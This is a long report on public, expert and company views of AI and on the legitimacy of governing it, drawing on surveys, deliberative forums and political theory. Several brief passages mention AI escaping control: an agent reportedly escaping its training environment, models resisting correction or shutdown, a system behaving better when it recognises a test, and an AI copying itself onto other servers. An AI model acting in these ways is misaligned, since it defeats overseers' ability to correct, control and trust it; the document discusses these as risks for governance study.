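Critics of these exercises object that people who volunteer differ from people who refuse. The Swiss organisers published enough figures to check:

| Share of each group | All 734 respondents | The 177 volunteers | The 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
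| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

About 15% of right-leaning respondents volunteered, compared with about 25% of others who gave a political position. People from Vaud were keener to volunteer, probably because EPFL is there and they could sleep at home. The lottery partly corrected the political gap and more than reversed the gap in education.

However, the lottery had no target for people's views on AI, and the report doesn't compare the volunteers' views with everyone else's. The organisers could easily make that comparison, because all 734 respondents answered the same questions about AI, but it couldn't include the nine in ten people who never replied. EPFL suspects that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about it, and an assembly on AI should hear from them.

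Meta's 2023 forum had a similar problem because its participants were self-selected. YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panels. A third of the 16,344 people it interviewed were interested in the forum, and 39% of those invited took part. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) still call the results "generalizable to the general population" in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The control group doesn't solve the problem, because its members had also expressed interest. Comparing the two groups can show whether deliberation changed the minds of willing people, but not whether unwilling people think differently.

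Self-selection is a bigger worry for assemblies than for ordinary polls, because giving up two weekends demands much more than answering ten questions on a phone. Paying people and covering childcare would help, but more people would still refuse an assembly than a poll. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such exercises worldwide and cites growing evidence that they produce well-reasoned recommendations. It also acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

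### Liking AI more and still wanting control

Deliberation seems to weaken blanket objections to AI more than it weakens the demand for human control. In a deliberative poll summarised on CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked participants about using AI to help decide where refugees are resettled, who joins a welfare-to-work programme, and who gets parole. After learning about these cases, participants were more supportive overall of using AI in the decisions. The study included a control group for comparison.

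In the Rutgers poll, only about a quarter of Americans would accept AI as an assistant in parole decisions. The results from Arnesen and colleagues suggest that more might accept it if they learned what the assistant would do. Those results give much less reason to expect more people to let AI decide alone, because people can support using AI in a decision without wanting it to make the decision.

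Ordinary polls mostly measure whether people want AI controlled, while deliberative forums can explore what kind of control would be enough. For AI agents, an approval step addresses much of the concern. For AI glasses, most participants wanted to give the order themselves, and discussion strengthened that preference. So the demand for control becomes more conditional, but the conditions depend on the product and aren't always less strict.

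### Who chooses the questions?

Companies that back a forum can influence its results even when all the wording is neutral, because the agenda determines what participants can conclude. The two guiding questions Meta lists for the Industry-Wide Forum are how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should stop releasing agents would have had little opportunity to say so. Meta also chose the countries for the 2023 forum.

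Some descriptions of these forums make it fairly clear what result is hoped for. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), which presents Stanford's forums as one part of a larger programme, expresses hope for "AI-enabled collaboration rather than resistance or fear". The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2026 symposium, which the lab announced in *Understanding AI Adoption*, was partly about the obstacles people face in adopting AI. This framing treats reluctance to adopt AI as a problem to solve, although it might be a sound judgement.

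The organisers reply that companies are already releasing agents, so the practical questions can't wait. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that some trade-offs are unavoidable, since closer oversight takes more effort, and that people should be asked how they would settle them. That is a fair reason to ask about trade-offs, but it doesn't explain why "don't release it yet" shouldn't be one of the answers.

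The other worry is that briefing materials may favour the sponsor. If they did, participants should become more favourable to the sponsor's products, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, a change AI companies would welcome. But agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Participants in the forum on glasses became more opposed to recording without the wearer's involvement, though one in five of them agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

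The same problem can arise when no company is involved. The Swiss assembly met at EPFL, and an EPFL professor gave its main introduction to AI, including Swiss projects. In one proposal, members called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped build, among the examples. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may well have been right that nobody pushed them, and 57% of the survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But people can notice a slanted argument much more easily than the absence of a speaker who wasn't invited. Hearing from an economist who would rather spend the money on nurses, for example, might have led members to change the proposal.

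### What the companies changed

Malkin and Alnemr, in *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, examine the purpose and outcome of exercises commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to tell what came of Meta's forums from what the company has published.

In April 2024, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* said the company's teams were reviewing the first forum results on generative AI to help plan future work. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* later reported that the forum had helped a design and product team decide that AI agents should have "a more neutral user experience" by default. Meta also said that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy.

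The neutral default is the clearest change anyone can trace to these exercises, but it is still vague. To judge the exercise's effect, an outsider would need to know what the default was before, which products changed, and whether the team was already leaning that way. The change also concerns how an agent comes across to its user and has little to do with who is in control.

Stanford and Meta responded to criticism of the programme itself. CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promises both more disclosure of how Meta uses the results and calls to report back to past participants. On its general page about the forums, Meta says the findings can "inform product and policy decisions", possibly over several years, which leaves it free to ignore any of them.

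Meta's reading of the 2024 forum shows how much room there is to interpret the results. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* begins its findings with public support for "a vision for personalized AI" and then mentions limits. CDDRL's summary of the same forum puts transparency, consent and security first. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a product team would draw rather different instructions from them.

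Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary lists any product change that resulted from the Industry-Wide Forum. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Results that confirm a company's existing priorities give it no reason to change them. Companies could show that a forum made a difference by publishing their plans beforehand for, say, approval steps for payments, and then reporting whether those plans changed.

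The Swiss proposals are not binding either. EPFL offers them as material for political debate, and Salathé hopes to extend the exercise to the rest of Switzerland.

### Superhuman AI

As of late 2026, no forum or national assembly seems to have asked a cross-section of the public to deliberate on superhuman AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. Canada's youth forums, which ran from late 2025 into 2026, covered chatbots, information integrity, privacy and age checks, according to the *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums*.

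In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a recommendation for a permanent assembly in the United Kingdom. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* campaigns to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance.

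The Swiss assembly offers a small hint of what might happen. Its members could pick any issue, and loss of control wasn't among the five they chose, even though 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were seriously worried about AI becoming uncontrollable. Members may have thought jobs and scams were more urgent, or felt that a Swiss federal office could do little about an AI laboratory in California. The subject may also have hardly come up, since none of the speakers' listed topics included it.

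## How far apart are the public, AI experts and AI companies?

AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does. But the two groups largely agree that people need more control over it and that the government will probably regulate it too little. Two leading AI companies now also call for limits, but they want to keep building in the meantime. Most of the public wants proof of control before building continues.

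### The same questions for experts and the public

The best comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers 1,013 AI experts and a probability sample of 5,410 American adults, all surveyed between August and October 2024.

No complete list of AI experts exists, so Pew compiled its own from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew looked up email addresses for people in the United States and asked those who replied to confirm that they lived there and worked on AI. An "expert" could therefore be someone who trains language models or studies bias in hiring software. Pew left the experts' answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded.

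| Pew, 2024 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
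| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public, but they worry just as much about false information and bias. Only about one in ten people in either group think AI will be good for elections. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much.

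The similar figures in the last row of the table, 55% and 57%, don't show that experts want an off switch as much as voters do. Wanting more control over AI in your own life could mean wanting to turn off the AI summaries in a search engine, which isn't the same as wanting people to be able to correct or shut down a powerful system. Someone should ask both groups the AI Policy Institute's off-switch question.

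Experts are sometimes more pessimistic than the public about jobs, too. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

### What worries AI researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found the same pattern in a larger and more international group. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives at all, compared with 36% of the British public. Yet both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

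O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a study by Luye Bao and others that sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they see AI's risks and benefits. It classed 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public as ambivalent, meaning that they see high risks and high benefits. Another 10% of the scientists and 25% of the public were sceptical, which presumably means that they see high risks and low benefits. If so, about 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public see high risks, and the two groups disagree almost entirely about benefits.

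O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise, as a correction to public debate, that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what *one thing* most worried them about AI. The correction is weaker than it looks because they counted several closely related worries separately. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, 1.9% a lack of human oversight in decisions, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk (3.4% before rounding), these come to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell under two headings. The most common worry, malicious use, was named by 10.6%.

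We also learn little from a single-answer question about how seriously people take everything else. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could foresee such things. But a researcher can put that risk at 5%, a frighteningly high figure, and still worry more about fraud this year.

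Many researchers don't want to rush AI development. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most tasks.

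All of these surveys are old by the standards of the field. They predate AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Newer forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the American public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That gap is less than half the size of Pew's, but opinion hasn't necessarily converged, because LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research and may well be keener on technology than other Americans.

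In the next round, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The public thus thinks a major AI disaster is less likely than the other two groups do, even though it is gloomier about AI overall.

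A possible reason is that the public expects AI to improve more slowly. Asked when AI would manage 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. Weaker AI would cause fewer disasters and cure fewer diseases. The experts themselves put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. So far, AI has improved faster than the public expected. In May 2026 an Anthropic model reached a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, passing the 3 hours that the public had forecast for the end of the year.

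This can't be the full explanation, because people who expect weak AI shouldn't also expect it to take more jobs. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites an earlier study that points the other way, with American voters rating AI's society-wide risks as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Which group is more alarmed seems to depend on the risk and on when researchers asked.

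*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the newest expert survey on loss of control, covers national security. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Of these, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the highest level at which they would keep pushing for American leadership in AI. If those answers reflect their real views, most respondents think the country is taking at least as much risk as its lead is worth. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine points.

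But the question usefully separates how big people think a risk is from how big a risk they would accept. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues drew the same distinction when they asked ordinary Americans about human extinction.

### AI that can feel

In one survey, AI researchers and the public agreed on a forecast about AI with feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, which it defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

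Both groups thought it unlikely that such AI existed yet. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the median member of the public at 30% and 60%. Overall, the two groups' forecasts didn't differ significantly. But their views on what to do about it did:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public agree | Public disagree | Researchers agree | Researchers disagree |
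|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | not given | 41% | 40% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Each person saw only half of the statements, so each row is based on answers from about 410 members of the public and 290 researchers. Those samples are large enough to rule out chance as the reason for a 24-point gap over whether to build such AI at all.

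Most researchers (66%) also opposed a government ban, while the public was split, with 41% against and 31% in favour. Safeguards were far more popular, with 85% of the public and 68% of researchers wanting developers to start putting them in place now, though the statement didn't specify what the safeguards should guard against. Researchers rejected the idea that governments should *never* regulate such AI at least as firmly as the public did (78% compared with 70%). They seem to object to acting early and to blanket bans rather than to regulation itself.

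### What AI companies promise and what they do

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future. They call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

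OpenAI's conduct supports the statement in one respect. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. But in the same month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI hopes to find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself, so it hasn't fully worked out how to do this.

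The company argues that AI development should continue because AI already speeds up science, helps find treatments and strengthens defences against cyberattacks, and because competition between developers stops power from concentrating in one place.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers should slow down but not stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what AI can do. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

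Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It has brought in outside evaluators, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on making future models more capable, and that wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

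Fourteen days is a short delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After seeing the details, he thought 85 was more accurate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would go through six more generations after it starts improving itself. The waits would then add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days, and the delay would probably be shorter in practice, since human researchers and older models could keep working. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters in noting that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations, a far more serious delay. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have thought the promise would cost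 the company much.

Both companies argue that they can't slow the race by themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist has called "racing forward at all costs" absurd, and AI executives increasingly ask governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). This argument has some merit, because a company that stops for a year may lose its lead to a less careful one. But the pauses this autumn show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

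Other large developers set out their positions in 2025, before this argument about slowing down. That September, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover models that might resist people's attempts to direct them, change them or switch them off, which is very close to what this reference means by human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who headed Microsoft AI, argued in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* for AI that serves people and stays within set limits, and rejected talk of a race. In *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed giving everyone a superintelligence to pursue their own goals. He acknowledged new safety risks, but by control he mostly meant each user's control over their own assistant. Microsoft and Meta both set up teams that year to build superintelligence.

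These positions sound close to public opinion but differ from it on what to do while nobody knows whether AI can be controlled. Most American voters agreed that companies should demonstrate control before they build smarter-than-human AI, and OpenAI's proposal includes a test before each step. Under the voters' rule, companies would wait while the evidence is as uncertain as it is now. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely, which allows it to keep building while the question is unresolved.

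### Facts, acceptable risk and trust

Suppose an engineer tells Dana, the freight dispatcher, that a new AI system has a one in a thousand chance of escaping human control. Dana might disagree about the facts and think the real figure is one in twenty. She might accept the figure but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because she thinks one in a thousand is far too high. Or she might be willing to live with a one in a thousand risk but not trust the estimate, because the engineer's employer sells the system.

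Most of the gaps in this section fit one of these better than the others:

| Question | Size of the gap | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the country? | Experts 39 points more positive | Facts, mostly about benefits |
| Will AI reduce the number of jobs? | Public 25 points more likely to say yes | Facts |
| Will AI cause a major disaster by 2050? | Experts' estimate 27 points higher | Facts |
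| Should developers never build AI that can feel? | Public 24 points more likely to agree | Acceptable risk |
| May companies build superhuman AI before proving they can control it? | Most voters say no, companies in effect say yes | Acceptable risk and trust |
| Will companies develop AI responsibly? | Public 4 points more doubtful than experts | Trust, but hardly a gap |
| Will government regulation go far enough? | A few points at most | No real gap |

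The dispute about AI that can feel is the clearest case of the two groups disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable, because they made similar forecasts but drew different conclusions. They also disagreed partly about the facts, since a larger share of the public thought such AI would be dangerous.

Whether AI will be "good for the country" is also partly a value judgment. Two people could expect the same future, with cheaper medicine and fewer trucking jobs, and disagree about whether it would be an improvement.

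Experts at universities trust AI companies about as little as the public does, while experts at private companies trust them more. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Both groups of experts had similarly low confidence in the government. Of 350 foreign policy specialists surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

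Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so they have little reason to be reassured by a company's promises when they depend on tests the company designs and grades itself.

### Why the experts are more hopeful

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that AI researchers tend to attribute the public's worries about AI to a lack of knowledge, a view known as the "deficit model". Knowledge probably explains some of the gap, since people who learned about AI in Meta's forums became more positive about it. But among Americans the improvement was only 5 to 9 points, compared with the 39-point gap Pew found.

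*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. As with the Future of Life Institute's quiz, this could reflect which ideas the survey tested, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Still, the finding is some evidence against the view that the public would worry less if it knew what experts know.

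Self-interest from working at a company may explain some of the experts' optimism, but not most of it. Experts at companies do trust companies more, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 87% of all respondents thought the benefits at least balance the risks, so at least 83% of that group must have thought so too ((87 − 23) ÷ 77). Academics don't have stock options, although their grants and careers also depend on AI.

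People who like AI are also more likely to go into the field, and those who lose faith in it may leave, as Coxon did. The surveys add further selection because most researchers don't respond to them. Results can depend heavily on who takes part. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median, though the event's question was slightly different and came more than two years later.

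Pew's figures make it possible to measure one selection effect, the gender mix of the experts. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women were positive about AI's effect on the country. Since 56% of all the experts were positive, roughly three-quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, about 50% would have been positive, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. The shortage of women therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and female experts were more positive than men in the general public (22%).

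Self-interest and selection into the field do not easily explain why superforecasters are optimistic about AI. LEAP picks them for their record of accurate forecasts, not for working in AI, yet 69.8% of them expected AI to be good for the country, a larger share than among the experts. This is some evidence that careful thinking about the future leads to optimism, but superforecasters may also resemble AI experts in other ways, such as having secure, well-paid work.

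The last explanation is that experts are less exposed to the harm. Three-quarters of them expect to benefit personally from AI, compared with a quarter of the public. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers but only 25% were highly concerned about job loss in general, so at least 37% expected truckers' jobs to go without being highly concerned. Some of them no doubt thought that new jobs would appear elsewhere, but it is also easier to be calm about job losses in an occupation other than your own.

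In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them.

Exposure and selection probably explain more of the gap than the public's ignorance about AI does, but the evidence is thin because nobody has compared experts with members of the public who have the same education, income and job security. If most of the gap disappeared in that comparison, it would be hard to attribute the gap to ignorance.

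## What weight should public opinion have in governing AI?

Public opinion should count heavily in deciding how much risk AI companies may impose on everyone else, but much less in deciding whether a particular system is safe. Even this limited role is controversial, because some philosophers think voters know too little to be trusted with such decisions, and about half of Americans doubt that public opinion should play an important role in policy on scientific issues.

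In June 2026, 82% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Only 8% disagreed. Companies are still working to build such AI. Does the majority's view oblige them, or the government, to do anything?

### Where the right to decide comes from

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions. It differs from acceptance, since people may put up with a ruler who has no right to rule or resent a legitimate one.

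Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, finds two sources of democratic legitimacy in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Government *by* the people, which Scharpf calls input, means that decisions should come from the real preferences of those they bind. Government *for* the people, which he calls output, means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals and markets can't. Both are meant to explain why people should obey laws they voted against.

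*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput", meaning what happens between citizens' input and the resulting policy. Schmidt argues that officials should work efficiently, answer for their decisions, let citizens see the relevant information, and listen to organised groups.

Suppose a town council closes a school. The council has input legitimacy if the voters elected it, throughput legitimacy if it published the figures and held a proper hearing, and output legitimacy if the children end up better taught.

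If a superhuman AI system could escape control, deciding to build one comes close to deciding for everyone, because nobody could opt out. An AI company could object that it isn't a government and so needs no democratic mandate, any more than a bakery does, but people who dislike a bakery can shop elsewhere. People who think the danger is imaginary will reject this argument, and their disagreement with the 82% is then about facts. Whether or not the company needs a mandate, a government that lets it build the system is also making a decision, and that decision needs legitimacy.

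A large majority of the public favours waiting, but Scharpf argues that the will of the majority can justify a decision only if the majority also cares about the welfare of the minority. A rule that lets companies proceed once they have shown they can control their AI meets that condition more easily than a permanent ban, because the minority could still get the benefits it wants.

A company can achieve throughput legitimacy without waiting, but only if its process is open. If it demonstrated control of its AI in a test that only its own staff could see, outsiders couldn't hold it to account.

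Output is the companies' most promising source of legitimacy, because they can point to new medicines and scientific discoveries. If those arrive and people stay in control, the results will have been good. Democracies usually deal with bad results by replacing the people responsible and trying something else, but people who had lost control of AI could no longer do that. Delaying AI also has consequences, including deaths from diseases it might have helped to cure. Judging by output therefore means comparing two uncertain futures, and it can't settle the case until someone has estimated the risks.

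### Dahl's case against rule by experts

The political scientist Robert Dahl faced a similar problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). A small number of officials and strategists had made most of the important decisions about nuclear weapons, although everyone else's lives depended on them. Dahl called rule by a specially qualified few "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, and treated it as a serious rival to democracy. His reply to it runs roughly as follows:

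1. Governing well takes moral understanding, the will to act on it, and technical knowledge.
2. Specialists have more technical knowledge than other people, but this doesn't make them wiser about right and wrong or more devoted to the public good.
3. Decisions about nuclear weapons are moral as well as technical. For example, someone has to decide whether to threaten cities, and how much risk of war is worth running to deter an attack.
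4. Even the technical judgements rest on guesses, because nobody has experience of a war between two nuclear powers.
5. Specialists should therefore advise, but their expertise gives them no right to rule.

Dahl also distinguished between handing over a decision and giving up control of it. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can still ask questions, refuse, or find another surgeon. He thought Americans had given up control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

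The argument carries over to AI quite well. An engineer at an AI company knows far more than Dana, the freight dispatcher, about how a model might evade its safeguards, but he has no special knowledge of whether faster cures are worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control. Nobody has experience of superhuman AI either. In one respect the companies are in a weaker position than the nuclear planners, who at least answered to an elected president and depended on money from Congress.

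Dahl would probably not have treated the 82% as an instruction, however. He doubted that citizens understood nuclear strategy well enough to control it through ordinary politics. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he proposed choosing about a thousand citizens by lot to consider an issue for perhaps a year, which would allow far more thought than a few seconds spent on an online questionnaire.

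### Brennan's case for it

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known recent case for giving more power to people who know more. He compares elections to jury trials. If the jurors in a murder trial ignored the evidence, or convicted the defendant because they disliked his face, their verdict would wrong him and nobody should enforce it. Brennan argues that elections also impose serious decisions on people by force, so people have a right not to be subjected to incompetent ones. But voters have little reason to inform themselves, because a single vote almost never changes the result, and many follow politics the way fans follow a team.

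AI looks like a good example for Brennan's argument. Most of the 82% probably couldn't explain how developers train a language model. If the rule they favour delayed a cancer drug by three years, patients would die because of a decision by people who hadn't studied the evidence.

But an incompetent jury doesn't give the defendant the right to decide his own case. Brennan's principle counts against leaving the decision to uninformed voters, and it seems to count at least as much against leaving it to companies that profit from one of the answers. (Brennan was writing about political power, and he might deny that building AI is an exercise of it.)

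His remedies also don't fit AI governance well. One is a council of knowledgeable citizens that can veto laws but can't make them. Such a council could strike down a law requiring companies to prove they can control their AI, but it couldn't stop a company from building AI without that proof.

Another of his ideas is to test what voters know and then estimate what the public would want if everyone were well informed. Whoever wrote the test could make this "informed" public stricter or more relaxed than the real one, depending on what counted as being informed. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people who scored high on a quiz about AI's abilities were more cautious than low scorers, while people who worked in AI or rated themselves as experts were more open to unrestricted development. Low scorers were also the only knowledge group that put technology companies first when asked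 who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. If a test took away their votes, the companies would lose some of their most trusting supporters.

In a spring 2026 survey, Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's *How Americans' Views Have Changed Under Trump* (2026), Americans read arguments for and against making people pass a test of political knowledge before voting. Afterward, 22% supported the idea, 50% opposed it and 28% were unsure. That doesn't refute Brennan, who expects uninformed people to be wrong about things like this. The philosopher David Estlund has a better answer in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he imagines saying to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing more about AI gives others a reason to listen to you, but it doesn't by itself show that they must obey you.

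### Facts for experts, risk for the public?

One compromise is for experts to settle the facts and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a broader version, in which citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to legislators and specialists.

Many Americans seem to want something similar. *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of adults think scientists should take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, but only 29% agree that science should set society's goals. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, respondents wanted 57% of future debate about AI policy to focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

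The compromise works up to a point. Suppose citizens decide that an AI system may have at most a one in a million chance of escaping control each time it runs. Engineers can then work out how many test runs it must complete without an escape. If each run is independent and the true chance of escape is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the system is within the limit, the engineers need a test that a system right at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of passing. That takes about 3 ÷ p runs, or three million.

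Someone also has to choose the 95% confidence level. If the engineers wanted to be 99.9% confident, they would need about 6.9 million runs. The stricter standard would let fewer dangerous systems through but keep safe ones waiting longer, so choosing a standard means deciding which mistake is worse. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in 1953, observing that people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

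The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A system that recognised a test and behaved better during it could pass three million times and still escape on its first real job. Engineers have no formula for how much to worry about this, and those eager to release the system may worry less.

Experts also disagree about the facts. When AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, their mean answer was about three times their median, which suggests that some thought the risk was far higher than most of their colleagues did. Deciding what to do when experts disagree isn't a purely technical question.

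The compromise therefore needs amending. The public, through its representatives, should set the limit on risk and decide how confident the testers must be and who has to prove what. Specialists who don't work for the developer should run the tests and publish the results. The 82% were mostly expressing a view about who has to prove what, and voters have as much right as anyone to decide that. Nobody should use a poll to decide whether a particular company has met the standard.

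In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes a similar division of roles over time. Before anything goes wrong, an assembly says what society values, how much risk it will bear, and what officials may do in an emergency. When an incident happens, specialists diagnose it and officials respond within the agreed limits. Afterwards, an assembly reviews whether the officials acted properly. This seems sensible, since an assembly would probably deliberate too slowly to handle an emergency such as an AI system copying itself onto other people's servers.

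### Thin opinions, wrong majorities and people without a vote

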